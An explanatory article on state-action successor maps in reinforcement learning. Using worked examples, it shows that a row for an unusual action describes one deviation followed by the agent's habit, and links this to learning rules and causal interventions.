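# State-action successor maps: what they say about one different action and about a different way of behaving

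## What is a successor map, and whose behaviour does it assume?

A successor map is a table that predicts where an agent will go. For each state the agent can be in, the table gives the expected number of future visits to every state in the environment, with sooner visits counting more than later ones. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting and receiving rewards. Most papers call the table the successor representation.

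*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor map as a way to decide which states a learning system should treat as alike. Two states count as similar if similar states tend to follow them. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a walled room. Two points on either side of a wall are close together on the floor plan, but the successor map places them far apart because an agent needs many steps to walk from one to the other. Engineers now use such maps to carry learning over from one task to another, and neuroscientists use them as models of the brain.

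What "tend to follow" means depends on what the agent does, so every successor map has some particular way of behaving built into it.

### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. When the agent arrives in a state s, it receives a reward R(s), which may be positive, negative or zero.

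A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A successor map assumes that the agent follows its habitual policy.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three states: hall, kitchen and dock. From the hall it can go to the kitchen or the dock. In the kitchen it can stay or go to the dock, and at the dock it can stay or go back to the hall. Its moves always succeed, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. Under its habitual policy, it goes from the hall to the kitchen or the dock with equal probability, always goes from the kitchen to the dock, and stays at the dock once there.

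The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A visit that comes t steps later than another counts γ^t times as much. With γ = 0.9, a visit one step later counts 0.9 times as much, and one ten steps later about 0.35 times as much. Discounting keeps the totals finite when the future has no end, and it sets how far ahead the predictions effectively reach.

### Counting future visits

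The successor map M(s, x) is the expected discounted number of future visits to state x, starting from s and following π throughout. The next state has weight 1, the one after it γ, then γ², and so on. From the hall, the robot goes next to the kitchen or the dock with equal probability. From the second step on, it is always at the dock, which adds 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits. The hall's row of the map is therefore 0 for the hall, 0.5 for the kitchen and 9.5 for the dock.

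For larger problems the same sum has a compact matrix form. Let P_π be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, with entries

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Its square gives the two-step probabilities, its cube the three-step ones, and adding them all up with their discounts gives

M = P_π + γP_π² + γ²P_π³ + … = P_π(I − γP_π)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The last step is the matrix version of the school formula for a geometric series. The policy appears in every term, because P_π already has the agent's choices averaged into it.

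Papers differ in which state they count first. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the next state, as in the formula above. Machado and colleagues also count the present state, at weight 1, which multiplies the weight of every later visit by γ and changes the formula to (I − γP_π)⁻¹. Multiplying the next-state map by γ and adding 1 to each state's entry for itself converts it to this version. The robot's hall row becomes 1, 0.45 and 8.55. The row sums to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), in both versions, so readers can't tell from the total which convention a paper uses. A state's entry for itself is a better clue, because it is always at least 1 if the present state counts.

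Multiplying the next-state map by 1 − γ gives the normalised map, whose rows each sum to 1. In *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, Janner (2021) interprets its entries as the probability of the process stopping in each state, if it has probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. For the robot in the hall, with a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the probabilities are 5% for the kitchen and 95% for the dock.

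The map leaves out timing and order. An entry of 9 for the dock could come from a robot that parks there for good after one step or from one that comes and goes over a longer period. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off. The agent stores the answer to one kind of query about the future, so retrieving it takes little computation, but loses the detail it would need for other queries.

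A successor map depends on the policy the agent is assumed to follow. Carvalho and colleagues compute the map for the same maze and starting state under two policies, one that moves at random and one that takes the best route to a goal. One state on the shortest route has an entry of 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. States off that route have entries of exactly zero under the optimal policy, although nothing blocks the way to them. A zero can therefore mean either that the agent cannot reach a state or that it never goes there under the assumed policy.

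### Fixing the first action

An agent that has to choose between actions needs a separate prediction for each. The state-action successor map M(s, a, ·) supplies it: the same discounted count of visits, when the first action is a and the habitual policy chooses all later ones. (The dot stands for the whole row, one entry per state.) It obeys a recursion:

M(s, a, ·) = P(· | s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, ·).

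The first term is the probability of each next state, given the action. The second is the ordinary successor map from each possible next state, discounted by one step. The chosen action a affects only which next state s′ the agent reaches, because M(s′, ·) depends on the habitual policy and not on a. The behaviour assumed after the first action is called the continuation. Here it always follows the habitual policy, even when that policy would never pick a.

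For the robot in the hall, going to the kitchen gives 1 discounted visit to the kitchen and 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the dock. Going straight to the dock gives 10 to the dock. The policy picks each action half the time, so averaging the two rows gives the hall row of the ordinary map, 0.5 and 9.5. The first action directly determines one of the ten discounted visits in each row. The other nine depend on the state it leads to and the policy the robot follows from there.

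Verbal descriptions of this map don't always mention the policy that chooses the later actions. Machado and colleagues describe it in full, with the agent starting in s, executing a, and following π thereafter. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describe their state-action map as a measure of how often the agent reaches a state when it chooses action a in state s. Their formula is correct and includes π, but their verbal description omits this policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the whole family of such predictions "with respect to some policy".

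### Rewards and features in place of visits

Once the expected visits are known, expected reward is a matter of multiplication. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking a in s and then following the policy. It equals the sum, over all states, of the expected visits to a state times the reward for being there:

Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) R(x).

Suppose the robot earns 3 for arriving in the kitchen and 0.2 for each step at the dock. From the hall, the kitchen action is then worth 1 × 3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the dock action is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2. Of the 4.8, 1.8 comes from steps at the dock, and it is included only because the robot habitually parks there after visiting the kitchen. Q therefore rests on the same assumption about later behaviour as the map.

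Because visits and rewards are kept separate, the owner can make the kitchen off limits by setting its reward to −1, and the action value drops to 0.8 with no new learning about movement. Girstl and colleagues use this for agents that must avoid penalised areas whose locations may change. But a new reward usually calls for a new policy as well, and the old map still predicts visits under the old policy. Carvalho and colleagues therefore treat values recomputed in this way as a good first guess that needs correcting as the agent's behaviour changes.

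A table with an entry for every state is impractical in a large environment. Successor features replace the states with a short list of chosen features and predict the discounted total of each. For the robot, the features might be "charging", which is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, and "making noise", which is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The successor features of going to the kitchen from the hall are 9 for charging and 1 for making noise. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features are the same as the successor map.

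The policy matters just as much. Carvalho and colleagues describe a kitchen agent that knows one policy for opening the fridge and another for opening a drawer. Its successor features predict an apple and milk under the fridge policy, and a fork and knife under the drawer policy.

A general value function predicts the discounted total of any signal, called the cumulant. If the cumulant is reward, the result is an ordinary value function, and if it is visits to a single state, the result is one column of the successor map. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a textbook-length overview, groups general value functions, successor representations and successor features as predictive representations. They add up different quantities, but all use the same recursion and require a policy to be specified.

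### How an agent learns the map

The matrix formula requires the transition probabilities, which an agent generally does not have. It can instead learn the map from experience by temporal-difference learning, in which it corrects each prediction using the next observation and its own later prediction. Suppose it takes action a in state s, arrives in s′, and the policy's choice there is a′. For every state x, the update is

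M̂(s, a, x) ← M̂(s, a, x) + η [ 1(s′ = x) + γ M̂(s′, a′, x) − M̂(s, a, x) ].

The hat marks an estimate, η is a small learning rate, and 1(s′ = x) equals 1 if the agent has just arrived in x and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the visit just observed plus the discounted prediction from the next step, minus the old prediction.

Suppose the robot is partway through learning, and its estimates for going from the hall to the kitchen are 0.8 visits to the kitchen and 4 to the dock. Its estimates for going from the kitchen to the dock are 0 visits to the kitchen and 6 to the dock. It now goes from the hall to the kitchen, and its policy picks the dock as the next destination. With η = 0.1, the kitchen error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the kitchen estimate rises to 0.82. The dock error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, so the dock estimate rises to 4.14. After many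 steps, with a learning rate that shrinks suitably, the estimates settle at the correct values of 1 and 9.

The policy's later choices affect the update through a′, in the term γ M̂(s′, a′, x). If the robot's policy were to stay in the kitchen, the update would use the row for staying, and the prediction for the hall would gradually shift towards a future spent in the kitchen. The observed visit 1(s′ = x) depends only on the first action and the environment.

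This also means that the policy inside a map can differ from the one that produced the data. The standard update draws a′ from π. Girstl and colleagues instead replay stored steps from the agent's past and set a′ to the action that the current network rates highest. Their agent sometimes acts at random during training to explore, but its map describes what happens if it always takes its top-rated action after the first action.

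When a dataset records several agents, "what the agent usually does" can have two different meanings, depending on the learning method. Suppose one recorded route runs from A through a crossing to B, and another runs from C through the same crossing to D. Lawson and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning on such data approximates the map of a single blended policy, which may take either exit at the crossing. That map includes some visits to D from A, although no recorded agent went from A to D. Methods that learn by sampling later states from the same recorded route approximate an average of the separate agents' maps, in which the entry for D from A is zero.

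A readout of an agent's expectations is any procedure that turns its internal quantities into a statement about what it expects. Successor maps are attractive for this because their entries come from the agent's own learning and refer to states that a person can often name. A single lookup also summarises the whole discounted future without a step-by-step simulation, and explanation methods such as belief maps make use of this.

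## What does the map say about an action the agent does not usually take?

In the recursion for M(s, a, ·), the action a determines only the first transition, and the agent's usual policy determines everything after it. The row for an unusual action therefore describes an agent that takes that action once and returns to its usual policy on the next step.

### One trip to the café

Suppose an agent can go to the café or the library at every step, and always goes to the library. Staying put counts as another visit. Both places offer the same two choices, so the starting place doesn't matter and the map needs only one row per action. The library row is 0 for the café and 10 for the library. The café row is 1 for the café, because the agent goes there once, at weight 1, and 9 for the library, because it goes there at every later step (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9).

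An agent that always chose the café would score 10 for the café and 0 for the library, but the map doesn't contain those figures. Averaging the two rows can't produce them either. Neither row describes an agent that chooses the café more than once, so any weighted average has at most one café visit. Someone who uses the café row to learn what this agent would be like as a regular café-goer will find a future that is 90% library. In some cases, that error is enough to change which of two options looks better.

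Murphy defines the state-action map correctly, with π choosing every action after the first, but in the December 2025 edition the recursion on the next line has M(s′, a, ·) instead of M(s′, a′, ·). This is plainly a misprint, since the update rule just below it includes the prime. A programmer who copied the recursion literally would compute the map for an agent that repeats its first action at every step, which is a change in its way of behaving, not just in one action. The café entry c would then satisfy c = 1 + 0.9c, so it would be 10, the figure for an agent that always goes to the café.

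### Several trips in a row

The agent could also do something between visiting the café once and always visiting it, by choosing the café k times in a row and then returning to its habit. Its café visits then have weights 1, γ, γ², …, γ^(k−1), which add up to (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is 10(1 − 0.9^k), and the library gets the rest of the total weight of 10.

| Café choices before the habit resumes | Café | Library |
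|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 22 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| No end | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The state-action map gives only the top row of this table. The agent has to choose the café seven times in a row for the café to get more than half of the total, and 22 times for it to get nine-tenths.

Researchers who plan with several policies use more general versions of this calculation. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the map of an agent that follows one policy for k steps and another after that. In its main case, the agent heads for a subgoal and switches policies when it arrives, so k is random. The proof averages the k-step maps over the possible arrival times.

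In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), the agent switches to the next policy in a sequence with a fixed probability α after each step. The paper shows that the resulting map is a weighted mixture with one component for each policy. For the café agent, the expected discounted number of café visits becomes 1/(1 − γ(1 − α)). If α is 0.2, the agent stays at the café for five steps on average, and this number is 3.6. A stay of exactly five steps gives a slightly higher 4.1, because the extra visits in a longer stay come late and are heavily discounted. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary café row, and setting it to 0 gives the row for the permanent café-goer.

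### Looking further ahead gives the habit more weight

The split between action and habit is easiest to see in the normalised map, whose entries sum to 1. Writing m for M times (1 − γ), the recursion becomes

m(s, a, ·) = (1 − γ) P(· | s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′, ·).

The first transition accounts for 1 − γ of the map's total weight, and the later transitions, which follow the agent's usual policy, account for the remaining γ. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) describes this as a mixture of the one-step transition and the map evaluated at the next state and the action the policy chooses there.

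Carvalho and colleagues use this mixture to generate samples for training a neural network. They draw the next state s′ that follows from a, and with probability 1 − γ they stop and return s′. Otherwise, they draw the next action from π and sample from the network's current prediction for s′ and that action. With γ = 0.9, about 100 of every 1,000 samples for the café action stop at the café after the first transition. The other 900 or so continue under the habit, and a trained network predicts the library for all of them.

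People usually raise γ to predict further into the future, but this also shrinks the café's share, which is 50% at γ = 0.5, 10% at 0.9, 1% at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. This is harder to see in the unnormalised map, where the café entry stays at 1 while the library entry climbs from 1 to 9, 99 and 999. A long run of unusual choices also has less effect. To bring the café's share up to 90%, the agent would have to choose the café 230 times in a row at γ = 0.99, compared with 22 times at γ = 0.9. Setting γ to 0 removes the habit's effect on the map completely, but then the map predicts only the next state.

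The first transition directly contributes a share 1 − γ of the total. The action's influence can be larger than that, because it also determines where the habit starts. If the agent's habit were to stay wherever it was, choosing the café once would give 10 and 0, though nine of those ten visits would still come from the habit.

### Which policy supplies the continuation?

The example specifies the agent's habit. In a trained agent, the continuation depends on which next action a′ the learning rule uses in its update, and common rules differ in how they choose it.

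One choice is the action the agent actually took next. The algorithm SARSA uses this action, and is named after the data in each update (state, action, reward, state, action). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives short programs for SARSA and the related algorithm Q-learning. In both, the agent usually takes its top-rated action, but with probability ε = 0.1 it picks an action at random in order to explore. SARSA's update uses whichever action this procedure selects, so its predictions include the effects of exploration. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) makes the same point about SARSA's action values.

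Suppose the library is the café agent's top-rated action and the agent picks at random on 10% of steps (ε = 0.1). Half of those random picks land on the café, so the agent goes there on 5% of later steps. Its café row becomes 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 for the café and 8.55 for the library. With ε = 0.5, the values would be 3.25 for the café and 6.75 for the library. If the owner then switches exploration off, the agent goes to the library every time, but the map still describes how the agent behaved when it was exploring to gather the data.

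How the agent explores affects the map, as does how much it explores. *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation* (Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2022) compared two agents in a pair of rooms joined by a one-cell gap. One moved at random. The other did too, but could also choose to follow a wall until it ended. The comparison used the ordinary map, without a separate row for each action, and measured the distances between the rows for different cells. The relative distances were much smaller for the agent that could follow walls, although both agents explored the same rooms.

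Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action in its update, whatever the agent did next. Carvalho and colleagues give a corresponding rule for successor features, which uses the predicted features for the next action with the highest value for the current task. With this rule, the café row settles at 1 and 9 at any exploration rate.

But the top-rated action depends on the reward. If the owner starts rewarding café visits heavily and the agent keeps learning, going to the café becomes the top-rated action. Its row changes to 10 for the café and 0 for the library, and the row for "go to the library" changes to 9 for the café and 1 for the library. The rows change even though the roads and doors have not, because the "go to the library" row now describes an agent that makes one trip to the library and otherwise goes to the café.

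Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they revisit while their policy is still changing. Suppose the café agent spent its first 1,000 steps going to the café and has gone to the library ever since. If the buffer holds the whole history and the update uses the stored next action, the café entry settles at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 9.9, because 999 of the 1,000 café choices are followed by another café choice. The café row therefore still describes the agent's old habit almost perfectly.

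The alternative is to keep the stored transition but choose a new a′ with the current policy, for example by taking the action that now ranks highest under it, as in the rule from Carvalho and colleagues. The predicted continuation then follows the current policy with a delay, because the update also uses the map's existing prediction for the next step, which may date from an earlier policy.

We can calculate this delay for the café agent. Its map was accurate while it always went to the café, and then its policy switches to the library. If each sweep replaces every entry with its new target, the café entry is 1 + 9 × 0.9^n after n sweeps. It falls from 10 to 4.1 after ten sweeps and 1.9 after 22, and eventually approaches 1. Real learning rules take much smaller steps, so they take longer.

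A cleaner solution is to name the policy in advance. McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, trained successor features for a collection of fixed target policies while a separate policy controlled the agent. In the simplest version of their update, the next-step prediction is an average over all possible next actions, weighted by the target policy's probabilities. The agent's own next action therefore doesn't change which future behaviour is being predicted, but its behaviour does affect accuracy, because the learning rule gives most weight to errors in the states the agent visits most. When the agent's behaviour changes, the distribution of errors across states changes too, even though the target policies stay the same.

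### Rare actions and badly trained entries

An entry for an action the agent almost never takes may be wrong, because in a table the agent updates the entry for a state and action only when it takes that action in that state. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that such an error can persist indefinitely. If the current estimate makes an action look unpromising, the agent avoids it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

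With ε = 0.1, the library-loving agent goes to the café about three times in its first 60 steps. If the café row starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, three updates bring its entries to only about 0.27 and 2.4, even if the library row is already correct. These add up to about 2.7, when the total should be 10. Checking the total can reveal this kind of error in a table, but not in a network that outputs probabilities, because those sum to 1 even when they are inaccurate.

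Neural networks add another difficulty because they fill in values for rare actions by extrapolating from common ones. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with pairs of agents on 57 Atari video games. One agent played and the other only watched. Both used a neural-network form of Q-learning and trained on the same data in the same order, but they started from different random weights. Their values tended to agree for the actions the player preferred but agreed less for other actions. After 100 million steps, their top-rated actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the watcher badly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

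The follow-up experiments mostly point to thin data and bad extrapolation. When the player explored more, the watcher's score came closer to the player's. Adding randomness to the game itself made little difference, which is consistent with the data lacking unusual actions. A larger replay buffer helped somewhat but seemed mainly to delay the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues also let the watcher learn from the player's next-step values. That stopped the overestimation, but the watcher still failed to learn properly in all but the easiest games. They concluded that learning from one's own predictions amplifies the errors but is not their root cause.

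These experiments measured action values, so they don't show how large the errors in a successor map would be. Still, the learning rules have the same form, and Carvalho and colleagues cite this work when they warn that learning successor features can become unstable in less explored regions.

The café row would contain 9 library visits even with perfect training, because it describes an agent that visits the café once and then goes back to the library. More data on café trips would therefore move the half-trained row from 0.27 and 2.4 towards 1 and 9, not towards 10 and 0.

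Collecting that data can change the continuation. Under SARSA, raising ε makes the agent go to the café more often, but it also makes café visits more likely at every later step of the prediction. Updates that use a fixed target policy avoid this conflict. McLeod and colleagues also reward the agent for actions that produce large changes in its predictions, which encourages it to go where those predictions are still poor.

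### What the row gets right

If the map is well trained and its continuation is the agent's current policy, the café row describes exactly where the agent will be if it goes to the café now and then carries on as usual. This holds even if the agent would never choose the café by itself, because the row is conditioned on the first action and doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to take it. Subtracting the library row from the café row isolates the effect of that single choice, which is one more visit to the café and one fewer to the library.

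"As usual" needs care when the action leads somewhere unfamiliar. An agent that always goes to the library has never had to choose where to go from the café. Calculating the map still requires a next action there, so it uses whatever the policy prescribes. If the policy is a neural network, that action may be extrapolated from places the agent knows better, so the row can reflect a "habit" that nobody has ever seen.

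The state s also has to include everything the policy responds to. If the agent has a hidden commitment, such as a tendency to keep going to the café once it has started, one visit changes what it does next. The row is accurate for such an agent only if the state includes the commitment.

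## How does habitual behaviour get credited to the alternative?

Someone who reads the café row as a description of a regular café-goer will misjudge where that agent would spend its time. If an action brings a benefit only after several repetitions, the same mistake can also make the best available behaviour look worse than doing nothing.

### A staircase

Suppose an agent is on a staircase with levels 0 to 3. At each step it either trains or rests. Training moves it up one level and gives a reward of −1, except at level 3, where the agent stays put and gets a reward of 4. Resting gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to level 0 from any level. The agent habitually rests at every step, so it never leaves level 0.

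In the row for training at level 0, level 1 has a count of 1 because the agent arrives there on the next step. The agent then rests, drops back to level 0 and stays there, so level 0 has a count of 9, like the library in the café row. Levels 2 and 3 have counts of 0. If the agent always trained, it would pass through levels 1 and 2 once each, giving them counts of 1 and 0.9, and then stay at level 3, which would have a count of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Level 0 would have a count of 0 because the agent would never return to it.

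The rewards differ even more. Arriving at level 3 costs 1 from below but pays 4 if the agent was already there, so we can't multiply visits by a fixed reward per level and have to add up the rewards move by move. Training once costs 1 and everything after it pays 0, so the action value of training at level 0 is −1. The action value of resting is 0. Always training is worth

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 4 × (0.729 + 0.6561 + …) = −2.71 + 29.16 = 26.45.

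All of these figures are correct. An agent that will rest at the next step whatever happens wastes its effort by training now.

### Where the inference breaks

The mistaken inference goes like this:

1. The entry for action a shows outcome X.
2. So behaving in the a-way leads to X.
3. So the agent expects X from behaving in the a-way.

On the staircase, a is training and X is a future spent almost entirely at level 0. The statement about the entry is true. The inference fails at the next line, which uses "training" to mean a way of behaving instead of a single action. The row describes one training session followed by endless rest. Few people would call that "training" if it were written out, but the row's label mentions only the first action.

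Only resting ever takes the agent to level 0, so all nine discounted visits to that level come from resting. Someone who takes the row to show what training does is therefore crediting training with the results of the agent's habit.

The inference would be valid with the added premise that the agent keeps training after the first session. If the agent's habit were to train, the row for training at level 0 would contain 1, 0.9 and 8.1 for the three upper levels, and it would correctly describe regular training. The stairs, the action and the row's label would be the same as before.

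The row isn't even weak evidence about whether regular training is worthwhile. Suppose training at level 3 gives a reward of R instead of 4. Always training from level 0 is then worth −2.71 + 7.29R, which is about 2,913 if R is 400 and −2.71 if R is 0. The action value of training at level 0 is −1 in both cases. Or suppose the stairs above level 1 are blocked, so that training there returns the agent to level 0. Regular training can then never reach level 3, but the row still has 1 for level 1 and 9 for level 0.

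Changing the discount factor has the same result. Always training beats resting only if γ³ is more than 1/5, or γ is above about 0.585. The action value of training at level 0 is −1 for every γ, so it is the same for an agent that should train and for one too impatient to benefit.

The payoff at the top affects the row for training at level 3, where a single session is worth 4, and policy improvement would have to start there. But the agent never visits level 3, and anyone asking what training would do for an agent at the bottom will look at the row for level 0.

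### Training a few times in a row

On this staircase, things look worse if the agent trains for a little longer than one session before it goes back to resting.

| Training sessions before the habit resumes | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.71 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 0.206 |
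| 10 | 3.49 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.61 | 12.50 |
| No end | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.10 | 26.45 |

The value falls with each of the first three sessions, because the agent incurs a penalty for every level it climbs and then rests before it can collect any reward at the top. Someone who stopped checking after three sessions would feel more confident in the false conclusion than someone who had checked only one. The fourth session is the first to bring a reward, which is barely enough to offset the penalties from the climb.

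*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses a limit of this kind to examine past decisions. Its method takes a recorded sequence of actions and searches for the best alternative that differs from it in at most k actions. Suppose the staircase agent rested at level 0 ten times in a row. If k is 1, 2 or 3, the best alternative is to change nothing. If k is 4, the best alternative is to train four times in a row. This holds with or without discounting, since the undiscounted total for four sessions is −3 + 4 = 1. A result of "change nothing" therefore means only that no alternative within the limit does better.

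We also have to choose whether the agent's other actions are replayed from the record or follow its habit. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that an alternative path may visit different states from the recorded one, where it may not make sense to impose the recorded action. The choice doesn't matter for an agent that always rests, because it rests either way. But suppose the agent's rule is to rest at level 0 and train at every higher level. Its record from level 0 would also contain only rests. If we changed the first action to training and then replayed the recorded rests, the agent would go straight back down. If we let it follow its own rule after that first action, it would climb to the top and stay there.

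### Two false reports

The mistake can lead to a false claim about the world, that training is futile, or about the agent, that it believes training is futile.

The report about the world is false because always training is worth 26.45. Anyone can check this by making the agent train for at least four sessions. The error is most likely to harm people who use the map for advice, because they would leave the agent at the bottom of the stairs.

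The report about the agent is false because the entry is an expectation about training once and then resting, not about training regularly, and that expectation is correct. The agent may have no expectation about regular training, which is different from having a low one. If it stores only the map for its habit, no entry gives the result of always training. If it also has an accurate model of the stairs, it could run that model forward, as Carvalho and colleagues describe, to simulate regular training and get 26.45. It would then have both figures, −1 and 26.45, without contradiction.

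We can't determine what the agent believes by making it train. If someone bricked up the stairs above level 1, "training is futile" would become true, but the row still wouldn't show that the agent believed it. To show that, we would need evidence about what else the agent has learned or can compute.

Someone who accepts the report about the agent is also likely to try the wrong remedy. They will think the agent is too pessimistic about training and give it more practice, which can't improve a row that is already accurate for the agent's habit. They may also use the supposed belief to explain why the agent rests. The action values are a reason not to train just once, because that would leave the agent 1 worse off, but they aren't evidence that it has ever compared a life of training with a life of rest.

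This mistake could be called "one-step counterfactual confusion", though that doesn't appear to be an established term. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) uses "one-step" in a related sense. It proposes a training method called one-step forward-backward representation learning, so named because it performs a single step of policy improvement instead of aiming for optimal behaviour.

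### Setting an action or replacing the rule

Causal models make the difference between training once and training regularly precise. In a structural causal model, each variable gets its value from a function of its causes and some random noise, and an intervention replaces one or more of these functions. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) writes reinforcement learning problems in this form. The environment's functions produce the next state, and the policy is the function that produces the agent's action from what it has observed so far. Running a different policy is therefore an intervention that replaces the policy function at every step.

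The row for training involves a much smaller intervention. It sets one action and leaves alone the function that produces all the later ones. Writing Aₜ for the action at step t, π for the habit of resting and μ for the rule "always train", we have:

- one-step deviation: A₀ = train, and π chooses Aₜ for every t ≥ 1;
- sustained alternative: μ chooses Aₜ for every t ≥ 0.

Both interventions start at level 0 and produce the same first action, but setting the action gives a value of −1, while replacing the rule gives 26.45. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a policy as a sequence of decision rules. Setting one action overrides one rule in that sequence, whereas regular training requires changing all of them.

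*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds this distinction into its diagrams by giving each decision one variable for the action and another for the rule that produces it. In the main example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker went, but not how hard they work. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm knowing, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if the system already hires graduates and −1.5 if it already rejects them. The paper then replaces the worker's rule with a lottery that sends people to university half the time, and lets the firm know. A degree is then unrelated to how hard someone works, so the system's best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

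This example shows that the two kinds of intervention can have different results, but partly for reasons that don't apply to the staircase. A lottery differs from forced attendance, and the firm adapts to the lottery but not to the forced choice. Hammond and colleagues note that, with a single agent, randomising a decision directly is essentially equivalent to changing the rule behind it. Likewise, forcing the agent to train on one step of the staircase has the same effect as giving it the rule "train" for that step only. The gap between −1 and 26.45 comes entirely from how many of the agent's rules change.

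In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) treat fixing a variable and fixing the mechanism behind it as separate basic operations. They prove that these two, together with adding a variable and removing one, are enough to build any causal intervention. Anyone describing an intervention in these terms has to say whether it fixes an action or a rule, which the word "training" leaves open.

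Mistaking a one-step deviation for a sustained alternative is a different error from mistaking correlation for causation. The second error could occur if an agent trained only after a good night's sleep and its recorded state left out how well it had slept, because predictions from its past behaviour would then mix the effects of training with the effects of sleep. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, notes that this problem does not arise if the recorded history contains everything the policy responds to. Predicting from an action the robot chose then gives the same result as setting that action from outside. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proves a similar result for action values, under a condition called action sufficiency. On the staircase, the level is the full state, so the −1 is the causal effect of a single training session.

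The word "counterfactual" in the label is also a little loose. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish "What if I do X?" from "What if I had acted differently?" and reserve "counterfactual" for the second question, which is about something that has already happened. To answer that question, *WhatIf* changes only the robot's action and keeps the actual circumstances fixed, including the mass of the objects, the friction and any disturbances.

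Questions about the past are also ambiguous about later behaviour. "What if the agent had trained on Monday?" doesn't specify what it would have done on Tuesday. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes how to combine single-step counterfactual probabilities into a model of a whole alternative trajectory. Using this model still requires a policy for the later steps.

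### Splitting the effect of one action

An action can affect the future by changing the state of the world and by changing what agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how much of an action's effect comes from each.

In one of their examples, a clinician and an AI system together treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment at each round, and the clinician can override it. In the recorded case, the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. About 45.6% of this effect passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the other 54.4% through the patient's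 condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues first keep the original action but change every later action to the one the agents would have taken after the alternative. The resulting change in the outcome is the part of the effect that passes through later decisions. They then switch the original action to the alternative as well, and the further change in the outcome is the part that passes through the state.

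We can do the same for the staircase agent, with resting as the original action and training as the alternative. After one training session, the agent would still rest at every later step. The part that passes through later actions is therefore 0, and the part that passes through the state is −1.

That zero means that the agent's later behaviour doesn't respond to the training session, not that later behaviour is unimportant. Later resting accounts for nine of the ten discounted visits in the row for training. But an action's effect is a difference between two futures, and the agent rests at every later step in both, so the later resting cancels out.

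Triantafyllou and colleagues found zeros of this kind in their experiments. In a grid world where two agents deliver objects, they forced one agent to pick up a different object than the one it was told to. The other agent didn't react, so its share of the effect was zero. In the sepsis simulator, they studied 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have made a failed treatment succeed. The clinician's share of the effect fell as their trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when they accepted every recommendation.

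The result is very different for the agent that rests at level 0 and trains at every higher level. If it trains once at level 0, its own rule then takes it to the top and keeps it there, which makes that one session worth 26.45. To measure how much of this value comes from later actions, we keep the first action as rest and make the agent train at every step after it. The agent then makes the same climb one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 26.45, or about 23.8. Changing the first action to training starts the climb one step earlier and adds the remaining 2.65. Later actions therefore account for 90% of the effect.

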